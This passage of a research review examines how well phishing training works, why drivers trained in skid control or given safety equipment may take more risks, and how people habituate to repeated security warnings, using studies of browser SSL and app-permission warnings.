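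Average sensitivity rose from 1.11 before the tutorial to 2.13 just after it, and the share of phishing emails that people spotted rose from 62% to 80%. The criterion did not change significantly, so people seem to have become better at telling phishing from legitimate emails, not just more suspicious. Sensitivity had fallen to 1.60 after four months, and after six and eight months it was no longer significantly higher than before the tutorial.

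Reinheimer and colleagues conclude that employees need a reminder after half a year. That timing is imprecise because most groups had only about 35 people. At that size, a gain has to be about 0.45 to be statistically significant, and the gain at four months was 0.49. A small further decline would have made the result non-significant, even if people still remembered much of the tutorial.

Other studies found that people forget their training, but at different speeds. Ho and colleagues cite one study in which the gains from a single session disappeared within a month, and others in which they were gone after four to five months. Luo, in *Phish me once, shame on you; phish me twice, shame on me*, gives a typical range of one to six months.

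Reminders seem to help. At six months, the German researchers gave some groups a text, a video, or two interactive examples, then tested them immediately. Average sensitivity was between 1.6 and 1.8, a partial recovery. A shortened, three-minute text produced no significant gain. The interactive examples also lowered the criterion from 0.12 to −0.43, so people who saw them caught more phishing partly because they had become more suspicious.

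Six months after the reminders, the video and interactive groups still scored significantly higher than people had before the tutorial. But the researchers could match the earlier and later answers of only 17 people in the video group and 12 in the interactive group. They report a significant gain for the text reminder in their results but write in their discussion that there was none. The reminders look worth testing in a larger study, preferably one that counts clicks.

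Forgetting probably explains little of the disappointing workplace results, because employees at UC San Diego Health who had just finished their annual course did no better than the rest.

### What the pooled analyses found

*Assessing the effect of cybersecurity training on end-users* (2024), a meta-analysis by the Leiden team that wrote the systematic review, pooled the results of 69 studies. It expressed each effect as d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much people vary. This d is not the d′ of signal detection. If scores follow a normal curve, d also gives the share of untrained people whom the average trained person would outperform.

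| Outcome | d | 95% interval | Untrained people outperformed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All outcomes | 0.75 | 0.58 to 0.92 | 77% |
| Knowledge, attitudes and other predictors of behaviour | 1.02 | 0.58 to 1.46 | 85% |
| Behaviour | 0.36 | −0.09 to 0.80 | 64% |

Training had a large effect on what people knew and thought. Its effect on what they did was about a third as large and not statistically significant. Prümmer and colleagues see "a clear inability of current training approaches to change behaviour". That is too strong, because the confidence interval for behaviour includes effects that would be very useful. The difference between the two effects is only just significant, if one treats the estimates as independent.

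The estimate for behaviour may also be too high. *The way forward for cybersecurity training programs* (Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog) reports that 48 of the studies measured predictors of behaviour and 33 measured behaviour, but some of those 33 relied on what participants said they did. The 0.36 comes from studies that compared separate groups.

The San Diego result was much smaller. Its odds ratio of 0.905 corresponds to a d of about 0.06, using the standard conversion (the absolute value of the log odds ratio times √3 ÷ π). An effect of 0.36 would have cut a click rate of 14% to about 8%, whereas the lessons in San Diego cut it to between 12% and 13%. Both results are compatible with the wide interval in the meta-analysis, but the San Diego estimate is far more precise and comes from employees at work.

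Koning and Bullee report that an earlier meta-analysis of training against social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access) also found a favourable, medium-sized effect, across 19 studies with 23,146 participants. Pooling studies can make an estimate more precise, but it can't remove a bias that most of them share.

Most of the 89 tests in the Leiden review were not experiments. The most common design compared the same people before and after training. Samples were often small, and many participants were not employees. Ho and colleagues write that studies of phishing training rarely include an untrained control group.

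Evidence on real incidents, the outcome that matters, is even scarcer. Ho and colleagues mention a study of 7,089 Korean organisations in which those that spent more time on security training had fewer incidents. But organisations that take training seriously probably also install updates and hire better security staff, which could explain the difference.

### Why the workplace results are worse

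People in laboratory studies pay attention to the training. In the German study, employees who got a reminder had to spend at least three or eight minutes on it, depending on the version, before they could take the test. In San Diego, by contrast, more than half of the lesson sessions ended within ten seconds.

The participants also knew that they were looking for phishing. Reinheimer and colleagues call their test a "best case" because security was people's main task. The screenshots showed the mouse pointer next to the suspicious link, with the real address visible, whereas an employee at work would first have to think of checking the link. Despite this help, people missed a fifth of the phishing emails immediately after the tutorial.

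Half of the emails in the test were phishing, far more than in an ordinary inbox, and the right amount of suspicion depends on how common phishing is. The untrained person in the earlier example flags 20% of genuine emails. If ten of 1,000 emails were phishing, that would mean 198 false alarms, too many to be workable for long.

Suppose that at work people tolerate a false alarm rate of only 1%. With the same skill as before, the untrained person would catch about 11% of phishing emails and the trained person about 26%. Training halved the share of phishing emails that people missed in the test, from 40% to 20%, but the same improvement in skill would reduce that share by only a sixth at work, from 89% to 74%. A real gain in the laboratory can therefore be much smaller at work, even if people forget nothing they learned.

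Some favourable results come from real workplaces, where these explanations do not apply. Ho and colleagues point out that in two such studies, including one by Kumaraguru and colleagues, clicks fell over time but there was no true control group. The later emails may have been easier to recognise. The gap that Rozema and Davis found between hard and easy emails is large enough that a company's click rate could halve without any learning if it started with hard emails and finished with easy ones.

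A larger workplace study provides stronger evidence. Siadati and colleagues analysed eight months of embedded training among 19,000 employees, who received random selections from 26 phishing emails. Training seemed to make people better at recognising persuasive attacks. The random selection makes it unlikely that easier emails explain the improvement, but the company did not randomly assign people to training or no training. Siadati and colleagues therefore had to rely on a statistical model to separate the effect of the lessons from differences between frequent and infrequent clickers.

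### When ignoring advice is rational

Researchers often treat low engagement as a failure of motivation. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argues that users who ignore security advice may be making a sensible choice. Everyone who follows the advice pays for it in time, every day, while only the few who would otherwise have become victims benefit. Advice is worth following only if

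cost of following it < reduction in the chance of harm × size of the harm

Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, applied this to the advice to check web addresses for signs of phishing. He estimated that phishing catches 0.37% of American internet users a year and assumed that each victim loses ten hours sorting out the problem. The average loss per user is then

0.0037 × 600 minutes = 2.22 minutes a year

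Reading web addresses for a minute a day takes 365 minutes a year, 164 times as long as the average user loses to phishing. Herley valued the time of 180 million users at $14.50 an hour, twice the minimum wage, and estimated that following the advice to read addresses would cost $15.9 billion a year, compared with $96 million for victims' lost time.

Including stolen money hardly changes the result. Herley estimated annual phishing losses in the United States at $60 million, or 33 cents per user, and banks usually refunded their customers. Under American rules, customers who reported an unauthorised transfer within two days were liable for at most $50, even if they had been careless.

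The factor of 164 depends on the assumption of a minute a day. A person who checks an address only when an email asks for a password might need five seconds each time, and could do that 26 times a year within the 2.22 minutes. Herley recommends dropping outdated security advice, ranking the rest by importance and directing training at the people most at risk. He praises a scheme, run by the PhishGuru team and an industry group, that replaced known phishing pages with lessons, because it took time only from people who had clicked. In San Diego, though, the group at risk was large, since more than half of the staff clicked at least once in eight months.

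The main reply to Herley is that his figures leave out harm to other people, which can be enormous when the victim is an employee. Rozema and Davis cite an estimate that one series of attacks cost the casino company MGM Resorts $100 million. Suppose a company with 10,000 employees has a 1% chance each year of a phishing attack that costs $100 million. The expected loss is $1 million a year, or $100 per employee, which equals almost seven hours of work at Herley's rate. A minute of checking every working day takes about four hours a year, so it would be worthwhile if it prevented at least 60% of such attacks.

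This reply shows that preventing phishing at work is valuable, but training is valuable only to the extent that it prevents phishing. If training cut the risk by 8%, roughly the relative fall in clicks in San Diego, it would be worth $8 per employee, or 33 minutes a year. That may be an overestimate, because an attacker often needs only one person to click. If an email reaches 50 employees who click independently, the chance that at least one clicks is over 99% whether each has a 12% or a 14% chance of clicking.

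The reply also leaves the employee's incentives much as Herley described them. The company bears most of the loss from a successful attack, while the employee has to fit the lesson between other tasks. An employee who closes the page after ten seconds may be making a reasonable choice for themselves, even if reading it would be better for the company.

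## Studies of whether people who feel safer take more risks

Risk compensation, the idea that people take less care when they feel safer or more skilled, may explain why phishing lessons seemed to backfire in the 2022 ETH trial. Psychologists raised the same concern about driving in the late 1930s. They argued that better brakes would not make driving safer, because drivers would learn how much sooner they could stop and would leave less room ahead.

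### Two theories and a formula

The economist Sam Peltzman starts from the fact that safety takes time and effort. Driving more slowly makes a crash less likely but the trip longer, so a driver picks a speed that balances the two. If a new device makes crashes rarer or less harmful, driving fast becomes less dangerous, so the driver speeds up a little. In this model, people typically trade part of a safety gain for speed or convenience. How much they trade depends on how much they value each, so the theory alone doesn't determine the amount.

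The psychologist Gerald Wilde made a stronger claim, known as risk homeostasis. He proposed that each person has a target level of risk and takes more care when the risk seems higher than that and less when it seems lower. According to his theory, the accident rate returns to its old level once people adjust to a safety measure. Only a measure that changes the target, such as a reward for years without a crash, would have a lasting effect.

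A simple formula covers both theories:

actual reduction = (1 − offset) × expected reduction

The expected reduction is what a measure would achieve if nobody changed their behaviour, and the offset is the share of it that people give back. Suppose that there are 1,000 crashes a year and better brakes should prevent 100 of them:

| Offset | Actual reduction | Crashes per year |
|---|---|---|
| None (0%) | 10% | 900 |
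| Partial (40%) | 6% | 940 |
| Full (100%) | 0% | 1,000 |
| More than full (150%) | −5% | 1,050 |

The formula is a rewritten version of one in Evans's *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991), a chapter of the book *Traffic Safety and the Driver*. The offset can also be negative, if a measure makes people more careful. Evans dislikes the term "risk compensation" because it assumes an explanation before anyone has established one, and he prefers "human behavior feedback".

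Evans also quotes an early objection to full offset from Smeed, who studied British road accidents. In 1949 Smeed accepted that drivers would tend to go faster on better roads, but saw no reason why this should always produce exactly as many accidents as before. Wilde's idea of a target risk would provide a reason. But in Wilde's theory drivers respond to the risk they perceive, so safety measures they don't notice could still protect them.

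The formula is harder to apply to training than to brakes, because nobody knows what reduction to expect from training. When a course fails to prevent crashes, its graduates may have become more skilled and then driven faster, or they may never have gained any skill. Evans lists driver education as a case of full offset, but only because studies had found no benefit. Better evidence of compensation would be a finding that trained people do worse than untrained ones, or that their confidence rises when their skill does not.

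### Skid training in Norway and Finland

From 1979, Norwegians who passed their driving test got a provisional licence and had two years to take two further courses, one on driving in the dark and one on slippery roads. *Phase 2 in the Driver Education* (Glad, 1988) found that the slippery-road course increased accident risk for a couple of years, while the course on driving in the dark reduced it. Both effects appeared only among men. Similar courses during basic training, before the test, had no effect.

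Glad attributed the result to overconfidence. According to a 1998 review by SWOV, the Dutch institute for road safety research, the slippery-road course concentrated on controlling skids rather than avoiding them. Graduates may have driven on ice more often and faster because they thought they could now cope with it. The course on driving in the dark taught people to recognise danger and did not train handling skills.

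Glad compared accidents before and after the courses began, without random assignment. A run of icy winters could have increased accidents on slippery roads without affecting accidents in the dark, but the difference between the sexes makes this explanation less likely, because icy winters should have affected women too. Early licensing can't be the cause, because these drivers already had licences. The study could not show why the two courses had opposite effects, and it did not test overconfidence directly.

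Christensen and Glad (1996) provide a second, weaker piece of evidence. They used three methods to study a slippery-road course for drivers of heavy vehicles. With each, they estimated that the course increased accidents, but only one of the increases was statistically significant. They concluded that the harm was uncertain but that the course clearly hadn't reduced accidents.

Norway abolished the second phase of training in 1994, which could have provided another test. The Norwegian Institute of Transport Economics (TØI) surveyed about 23,000 young drivers who got their licences before or after a change in the training rules and found no difference in accident risk, but the evaluation did not measure the effect of dropping the second phase.

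Finland made skid training compulsory in 1990. Researchers already suspected that such courses could backfire, so the Finnish course emphasised awareness of risk, including the option of avoiding slippery roads altogether. *The effectiveness of advanced driver training*, a review for New Zealand's transport agency (NZTA), describes an evaluation in which researchers sent questionnaires to 41,000 new drivers, half of whom had got their licences the year before the change. About three-quarters replied. The new course made no significant difference to accidents on slippery roads, for men or women.

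In a second survey of about 1,300 people, those who had taken the new course were more confident in their skills on slippery roads and less afraid of driving on them. The course's designers had tried to avoid raising drivers' confidence, but the increase did not lead to a detectable rise in accidents.

In *Long-term effects of the Finnish driver training renewal in 1990*, Katila, Peräaho and colleagues studied Finland's wider training reform, which included the skid course. They found that drivers who learned under the new system had fewer accidents, even after adjusting for how much they drove, and that the difference was clear among men. The reform changed much more than skid training, so this doesn't show that the skid course helped, but any harm it did was too small to cancel the other improvements.

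Some safety organisations describe the evidence in stronger terms. The International Road Federation's *Training Drivers To Have The Insight To Avoid Emergency Situations* (2014) lists both Norway and Finland as countries where compulsory skid training increased crashes, but the large Finnish survey does not support the claim about Finland. The paper also cites a meta-analysis by Elvik and colleagues of six studies of emergency skills training, in which crash rates rose by 12% among car drivers and 45% among ambulance drivers. It gives no confidence intervals for these figures. SWOV's *How useful is additional training after driving licence acquisition?* is more cautious and says that compulsory skid courses in Norway, Sweden and Finland either had no effect on crash risk or increased it.

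### Confidence without skill

Gregersen tested the overconfidence explanation directly in a Swedish experiment published in 1996. He randomly divided 53 learner drivers into two groups and gave each person a 30-minute session in a car fitted with equipment that simulates a slippery road. One group practised braking and swerving around an obstacle to become as good at it as possible. The other group learned that their ability to do this in an emergency was limited and unpredictable. A week later, everyone estimated their own skill and then took a test of it.

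The group that had practised rated their skill higher than the other group did, but the two groups did equally well in the test. With about 26 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only a large difference in skill, of roughly three-quarters of a standard deviation. It also had no untrained group, so we can't tell whether practice raised people's confidence or the other lesson lowered it. Gregersen measured how people rated their driving but didn't measure whether they took more risks on the road.

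Deliberately lowering drivers' confidence is difficult. *Differensiert føreropplæring* (Backer-Grøndahl and Ulleberg, 2008) evaluated a Norwegian skid course that treated learners differently according to their attitudes. Instructors typically put thrill-seekers and risk-takers in a car that was bound to fail a braking exercise, and more cautious learners in one that would succeed. Confidence rose among all types of driver, in both this course and the ordinary one. Part of the rise may reflect driving practice.

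The study can't show whether the tailored course was safer. Only 169 of the 476 people invited to the final survey answered it. Drivers who took the tailored course reported 28% more accidents on slippery roads per kilometre driven than those who took the ordinary course, but the 95% interval ran from 29% fewer to 84% more.

In a 1974 study that Evans describes, holders of a national car-racing licence in the United States had more crashes on ordinary roads than comparable drivers. This doesn't show that skill made them reckless, because people who like to drive fast are more likely to apply for a racing licence. Evans points out that without the skills they learned, they might have crashed even more.

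### Safety equipment as a natural experiment

Compensation is easier to separate from bad teaching in studies of equipment, because engineers can estimate how much a device should reduce harm if people's behaviour stays the same. In 1975 Peltzman analysed the safety features that American law had begun to require in new cars. Engineering studies implied that annual deaths would have been 20% higher without them. Peltzman concluded that drivers had offset virtually all of this benefit by taking more risks. His data over time suggested that fewer people had died inside cars, but that pedestrian deaths and non-fatal accidents had increased.

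Peltzman estimated how many people would have died without the rules by projecting from earlier years. Leon Robertson, who later studied the Connecticut schools that dropped driver education, reanalysed the data in 1977. He reported errors and found that the model had failed to predict death rates even before the rules began. If the projection was wrong, Peltzman could easily have missed a real benefit.

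Seat-belt laws allow a better test. A belt protects the people in the car but not a pedestrian in front of it, so if belts make drivers careless, more people outside cars should die. In a 2003 study of belt use across the United States, the economists Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that belts reduced traffic deaths overall, and they found no significant evidence that wearing them made drivers careless. The benefit was smaller than NHTSA had assumed, which could be because belted drivers took more risks, but could also be because the drivers most likely to crash were the last to buckle up.

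Evans reached a similar conclusion from older evidence. Deaths fell about as much as expected from the rise in belt use and the protection a belt gives in a crash. On a test track, drivers didn't systematically change their speed when they put on a belt or took one off. Evans judged that the offset for compulsory belts lay between −20% and 10%, so drivers might even become slightly more careful, perhaps because fastening a belt reminds them that they could crash.

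Most studies of cyclists' helmets also find no risk compensation. In a 2019 systematic review of 23 studies, 18 found no link between wearing a helmet and riskier behaviour, three had mixed results and two supported risk compensation. But cautious people may be more likely to choose a helmet, which would hide some compensation in the studies that did not assign helmets at random.

In part of Nigeria, 18 motorcyclists died in the two years after a helmet law, compared with five in the two years before, and the death rate per registered motorcycle rose by 171%. Evans doubts that the law caused the increase, because better record-keeping could have produced it and much larger studies of helmet laws did not find one. With only five deaths in the first period, chance could also explain much of the change.

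### Brakes, tyres and crosswalks

Drivers respond more to equipment that changes how the car handles. Anti-lock brakes keep the wheels turning during hard braking, which lets the driver steer and usually shortens the stopping distance. One researcher predicted from past accidents that these brakes would prevent 10 to 15% of severe crashes in Germany. Researchers randomly assigned taxi drivers in Munich to cars with or without the brakes. Some types of crash became less common and others more common, with no net change, and drivers with the new brakes seemed to take less care on snow and ice.

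This is the best of the equipment studies because assignment was random, so the Munich drivers didn't choose whether to have anti-lock brakes. Outside the trial, German cars with the brakes had more crashes than similar cars without them, but riskier drivers may have chosen to buy them. In the trial, though, a 10% fall in crashes would be hard to detect in one city's taxis, so its result doesn't prove that the offset was exactly 100%. The extra crashes were also less severe than the ones the brakes prevented, which suggests that the brakes still reduced harm.

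An experiment by Evans and Herman in 1976 measured the offset more precisely. Drivers waited at a junction on a private road and decided when it was too late to cross in front of an oncoming car. The researchers set the waiting car to accelerate quickly or slowly, and gave drivers a few practice starts at each setting. Quicker acceleration added 0.50 seconds to the safety margin, but drivers gave up 0.37 seconds of this by accepting tighter gaps, an offset of 74%.

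The table, which uses Evans's accounts of the research, arranges the cases by the size of the response.

| Change | Response | Offset |
|---|---|---|
| Protective beams inside car doors | Most drivers do not know about them | Assumed to be close to 0% |
| Compulsory seat belts | Little or no change in driving | −20% to 10% |
| Studded winter tyres | Faster through bends, but with more grip to spare | Partial |
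| Quicker acceleration | Crossing in front of closer cars | 74% |
| Anti-lock brakes in taxis | Less care on snow and ice | About 100% for crashes, less for harm |

These results count against risk homeostasis as a general law. If drivers always returned to a target level of risk, they should have offset nearly 100% of the safety benefit of seat belts, since everyone who wears a belt knows it is there. Peltzman's model fits better because it allows the offset to vary, although his own estimate of a virtually complete offset does not fit the later evidence on belts.

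The results suggest that people are more likely to compensate for a protection when they notice it during the task and can gain something by taking more risk. A driver can feel that a car grips or accelerates better and immediately use this to shorten the journey. A seat belt, however, feels the same at any speed and helps only in a crash. This explanation is an interpretation of a handful of studies that were not designed to test it.

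People also respond to added danger. Traffic deaths fell substantially in Sweden and Iceland when each country switched from driving on the left to driving on the right, although many people had expected more accidents, at least for a while. Publicity about the change may have helped, but it would have done so by making drivers more aware of an already obvious danger.

A safety measure that makes people feel protected without protecting them can increase harm. A study published in 1972 followed 400 marked pedestrian crosswalks and 400 unmarked ones for five years. Cars hit 177 people in the marked crosswalks and 31 in the unmarked ones. More people used the marked crosswalks, but the rate per user was still about twice as high there. Evans attributes this to the paint making pedestrians feel secure although approaching drivers were no more careful. Older or less mobile people may also have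 preferred marked crosswalks, which would exaggerate the effect.

The offset formula does not work if paint does nothing to slow cars, because the expected reduction is zero and there is no benefit to offset. In that case, any loss of caution increases harm.

### Why training can backfire

Training that raises confidence more than skill can make people feel safer than they are, as a painted crosswalk can. Graduates know they have taken the course, which meets the first condition for compensation. They can also gain by taking less care. A driver who trusts his skid control can make a journey he would otherwise have cancelled, and an employee who feels protected from phishing can get through her email faster.

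The gap between confidence and skill can grow after the course ends. The International Road Federation's paper quotes a review by Mayhew and Simpson, who note that drivers rarely need emergency skills and so tend to lose them. But drivers still remember taking the course, so two years later someone who has forgotten how to correct a skid may drive on a snowy night when an untrained neighbour would stay at home.

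A numerical example shows how this could increase crashes even if the driver is fairly cautious. Suppose that a course makes each icy mile 5% less dangerous, but a driver believes it is 20% less dangerous. To return to the level of risk he thinks he faced before, he would drive 25% more icy miles, since 1 ÷ 0.80 = 1.25. If he gives back only half of that and drives 12.5% more, his crash risk on ice becomes

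0.95 × 1.125 = 1.07

or 7% higher than before the course. He thinks he has kept much of the safety gain. The offset is more than 200%, because he is spending a gain that is mostly imaginary. Risk homeostasis can produce the same result, since Wilde's thermostat also runs on perceived risk.

Practice, like training, raises confidence, but it usually raises skill too. In TØI's survey, accident risk halved during the first nine or ten months of driving. If confidence generally grew faster than skill, the risk should have risen.

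The International Road Federation therefore recommends training drivers to be "well-calibrated", meaning that they spot hazards and correctly judge the risks and their own abilities. It cites research by McKenna, Horswill and Alexander in which hazard-perception training led drivers to take fewer risks, and says training in car handling has the opposite effect. An eight-hour Swiss course, described in the 1998 SWOV review, did not improve hazard perception or driving but did make people less likely to overrate themselves.

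It is less clear that such training prevents crashes. In the Swedish trial where professional lessons showed learners the limits of their skill, the trained group had as many collisions over two years as the group taught by parents. In Finland, confidence rose even though the training emphasized avoiding ice. SWOV's *What is the effect of skid courses?* says that courses on preventing skids do not seem to harm safety, but that people who have taken one seem less inclined to avoid slippery roads.

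Denmark's 1986 course, which taught car handling as well as hazard perception, had more encouraging results. NZTA describes a survey of about 4,000 drivers who learned before or after the reform. Those who took the new course had fewer crashes in their first 18 months, after adjusting for how much they drove. Multi-vehicle crashes fell by 17% and crashes during manoeuvres by 31%. Single-vehicle crashes, which often involve speeding or losing control, did not fall significantly.

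## Brain scans, field experiments and browser records on repeated warnings

Seeing the same warning many times can also make people less careful, even if they don't feel any safer. The email warnings that worked well in the 2022 ETH trial might lose some of their effect if a company used them every day.

### What habituation is

Habituation is the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus. Vance, Kirwan and colleagues write in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* that biologists have found it in every organism they have studied, from single-celled protozoa to people. Habituation saves an animal from spending energy on things that don't matter. If the stimulus stops for a while, the response partly returns, and a change in the stimulus can also revive it.

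One theory of habituation is that the brain forms a model of what it has seen, compares each new sight with that model, and responds less when the two match. This is involuntary, unlike laziness, where someone could read the warning but doesn't make the effort. Habituation also differs from habit, which is a learned action, such as clicking "OK" before the message has fully appeared. Some people read the whole warning, decide it is a false alarm and click through on purpose.

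All these people end up on the same web page, but they need different remedies. A warning that changes its appearance could regain the attention of someone who has grown used to warnings, and might also interrupt someone who clicks through them out of habit. It should make little difference to someone who has read the warning and doesn't believe it.

### Brain imaging and eye tracking

In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) looked for habituation with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which estimates brain activity from changes in blood oxygen. Activity in visual areas dropped sharply by the second time people saw a warning, and fell further after that.

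The drop could mean that people were getting tired in the scanner. In *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects* (2020), Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues tested this with 22 people, who saw 20 security warnings and 20 screenshots of ordinary software six times each, and another 20 screenshots only once. Activity in visual areas fell steadily over the six viewings, but the new screenshots still produced a stronger response than the final showing of the repeated images, whereas general tiredness would have weakened the response to both.

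Warnings produced more activity than ordinary screenshots in a few brain regions, including one associated with arousal. But the response to warnings faded at a similar rate, so alarming content does not seem to prevent habituation.

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues studied a longer period in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, scanning 15 people's brains once a day for a working week. Each day, they showed the participants 40 warnings four times each and asked them to rate how severe the warnings were. Half the warnings always looked the same. The others switched between four versions, which added a symbol, a red background, a jiggle or a zoom. An eye tracker counted fixations, the brief pauses in which the eye takes in detail.

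The average number of fixations fell 19%, from 9.1 on the first day to 7.4 on the fifth. Attention recovered overnight, but not enough to make up for the decline during the day. In the researchers' model for the whole week, fixations fell about a fifth more slowly for warnings whose appearance changed than for static ones.

These effects are modest, especially as the participants saw 160 warnings a day, far more than anyone would at work. Even on the fifth day, they looked at each image for over two of the three available seconds, although the rating task gave them a reason to. They also had no chance to obey or ignore a warning. Less attention does not necessarily mean less protection, because someone might glance at a familiar warning, recognise it and obey it.

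### Three weeks of app permissions

Vance and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which students installed apps on their own Android phones for three weeks. The researchers built an app store and pretended that somebody else ran it. Each weekday, participants chose three of ten unfamiliar apps to install and review. Before each download, a screen listed what the app would be allowed to do.

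The researchers had told the students to reject any app that asked to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record sound at any time or sell their browsing data. All the students had passed a quiz on these rules, and those who reviewed too many forbidden apps risked losing course credit. The students saw an average of 4.7 permission screens per weekday, and just over a third of the screens listed a forbidden permission.

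At the start, students rejected 87% of the forbidden apps. By the end, those whose permission screen always looked the same rejected 55%, while those whose screen kept changing rejected 76%. The analysis covered the 102 students who took part on at least seven days; 32 others had dropped out.

The students knew the rules throughout, so ignorance can't explain the decline. They may have learned that nothing bad happened when they installed a forbidden app, which researchers call the "crying wolf" effect. Vance and colleagues reply that this was equally true of both groups. That is a good answer for the 21-point gap between the groups at the end, but the group with changing screens also declined by 11 points, and false alarms could explain that decline. However, when the researchers asked about the forbidden permissions afterwards, the students' average concern was still 6 out of 7.

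The changing screens may have worked by breaking a habit of tapping "accept" as well as by reviving attention. It is also unclear how long the benefit would last. The researchers used 16 versions and introduced new ones every few days, but people might get used to the variety if every app and website did the same. The experiment still closely resembles the situation of a user who is repeatedly asked to approve an AI agent's next action.

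### What people do with real browser warnings

*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) tested whether people ignore all warnings, as these results might suggest. It used reports of 25.4 million warnings shown in mid-2013 to Chrome and Firefox users who had agreed to share usage data with the browser makers. The table shows how often people clicked through the warnings to the site.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
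|---|---|---|
| Malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Connection may not be secure (SSL) | 33.0% | 70.2% |

An SSL warning appears when the browser can't confirm that it has a private connection to the real site. Someone may be intercepting the connection, but often the owner has set up the site's security certificate incorrectly.

People obeyed most of the warnings they saw in five of the six categories. Earlier laboratory studies had found that people obeyed less often. In two of them, between 55% and 80% of participants clicked through slightly older versions of Firefox's SSL warning. More than 40% of the participants in one study said the laboratory had influenced them, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. Laboratory studies of phishing training, by contrast, tend to overstate its benefits.

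False alarms probably explain much of the difference between types of warning. Both browsers base their malware and phishing warnings on a Google list that is almost always right. SSL warnings are much less reliable. An earlier study found that configuration mistakes triggered false warnings on 20% of the thousand most popular sites that used SSL.

Within Chrome, people also clicked through the most common type of SSL warning most often (82% of the time) and fastest, with about half of those clicks coming within 1.7 seconds. They clicked through the rarer warnings about expired certificates 57% of the time, with about half of the clicks coming within 2.7 seconds. Akhawe and Felt see this as a sign of warning fatigue. But an expired certificate usually appears on a site that worked properly before, so people may have good reason to be surprised by the warning.

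The gap between the browsers has several causes. Firefox remembered by default that a user had accepted a site's certificate, while Chrome asked again every time. Suppose someone turns back from one site with a faulty certificate but visits another nine times. Firefox would record two warnings and a click-through rate of 50%, while Chrome would record ten warnings and a rate of 90% for the same behaviour. Chrome also blocked access to certain important sites, such as PayPal, when they had a certificate problem. Firefox let users decide, which would lower its click-through rate if they mostly turned back. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this difference in blocking could account for up to 15 of the 37 percentage points between the browsers.

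A warning's design also affects whether people heed it. In a 2013 experiment, Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues showed some Chrome users a copy of Firefox's warning (*Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning*). Those users clicked through 56% of the time, compared with 68% for Chrome's own warning. After allowing for a confirmation box that the copy lacked, the researchers attribute between a third and a half of the gap between the two browsers' click-through rates to design. Adding a picture of a policeman, a criminal or a traffic light to Chrome's warning made almost no difference. An extra click also deterred few people, since 98% of those who took the first step past the Firefox copy also took the second.

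Technical knowledge did not reliably make people more cautious. Linux is an operating system popular with programmers, yet 35% of Firefox users on Linux clicked through phishing warnings, compared with 9% on Windows. In Chrome the figures were 31% and 18%. Linux offers no special protection against phishing, though some of these users may have been curious, or confident that they would not give a fake site their password. The operating system is only a rough guide to skill, but the pattern gives little reason to expect people who know more about computers to obey warnings more. People also rarely looked for an explanation, clicking Chrome's "Help me understand" button on only 1.6% of SSL warnings.

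### A redesign that people obeyed but did not understand

Google then tried to write an SSL warning that people would understand. In *Improving SSL Warnings*, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues replaced terms such as "security certificate" with a short statement that attackers might be trying to steal the user's information. They also made the safe option a bright blue button and hid the link to the site behind the word "Advanced".

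The new text did little to improve understanding. In an online survey, the researchers asked what might happen if someone ignored the warning while checking email. Of those who saw the new text, 49% correctly answered that a hacker might read the email, compared with 38% for the old text. With only two possible answers, guessing would have scored 50%. The researchers also asked what a hacker could see if someone ignored the warning on a bank's website. Of those shown the new text, 65% chose every item on the list, including documents on their own computer, and only 18% chose just the bank statements.

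Obedience improved far more. The researchers randomly assigned some Chrome users to different versions of the warning:

| Text | Design | Turned back |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, grey background | 58.3% |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% |

The new text alone added about one percentage point, and the new design added another 26. When Google released the grey version to all Chrome users in 2014, the share who turned back rose from 37% to 62%, and was still 61% several months later. Most users saw at most one SSL warning a month, which may be too few for much habituation. The students in the app experiment saw almost five permission screens a day.

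Some people may have turned back only because they couldn't find the link to proceed, or may have opened the site in another browser. Felt and colleagues couldn't measure either, though they saw no complaints about a missing link. They also couldn't tell which warnings were about real attacks, so obedience is a surrogate for reduced harm here.

### How often obeying helps

The benefit of obeying warnings depends on how many of them are real. Suppose 1 warning in 1,000 signals a real attack. Someone who obeys all 1,000 avoids one attack and gives up 999 harmless pages. Someone who obeys 620, and can't tell which one is real, has a 62% chance of avoiding the attack and gives up about 619 harmless pages.

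Even an accurate detector can produce this many false alarms if attacks are rare. Imagine that attackers interfere with one visit in a million, and that the browser catches every attack but wrongly flags 0.1% of safe visits. A million visits then produce one true alarm and about 1,000 false ones:

share of warnings that are real = true alarms ÷ all alarms = 1 ÷ 1,001 ≈ 0.1%

If one warning in 1,000 signals a real attack, users are unlikely to learn from experience that the warnings are worth obeying. The chance that someone sees 100 warnings without a real attack is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%.

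Under Herley's rule for security advice, obeying warnings is worthwhile only if it saves users more time than it takes. Suppose that turning back takes two minutes, because the user has to find the information elsewhere, and that a victim of an attack loses ten hours, as Herley assumed for phishing. Obeying then saves time only if more than 1 warning in 300 is real. If only 1 in 1,000 is real, obeying all 1,000 takes over 33 hours and saves ten. If engineers removed 90% of the false alarms, about 1 warning in 100 would be real, and obeying would take less than three and a half hours for the same saving. Teaching people to obey the original warnings would make them lose more time.

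The break-even point would be very different for a dissident whose messages could lead to prison. People can also do better than these averages if they consider where a warning appears. In Google's survey, respondents rated an attack as more likely when someone was paying bills online than when someone was watching films. This is sensible, because banks seldom make configuration mistakes and criminals have more to gain from a bank account. Someone who heeds warnings on a bank's site but clicks through them on a familiar hobby site may have a high click-through rate and still be fairly safe.

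Experts face the same issue with medication alerts. Prescribing software can warn a doctor that two drugs interact, but the doctor may know that the patient has taken both safely for years and would then be right to override the alert. A hospital therefore can't judge safety from the override rate alone; it also has to check whether the alerts were appropriate for those patients. More teaching about drug interactions would not help a doctor who already knows about them and has stopped noticing the alerts.

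### Fewer warnings, safer defaults and firm blocks

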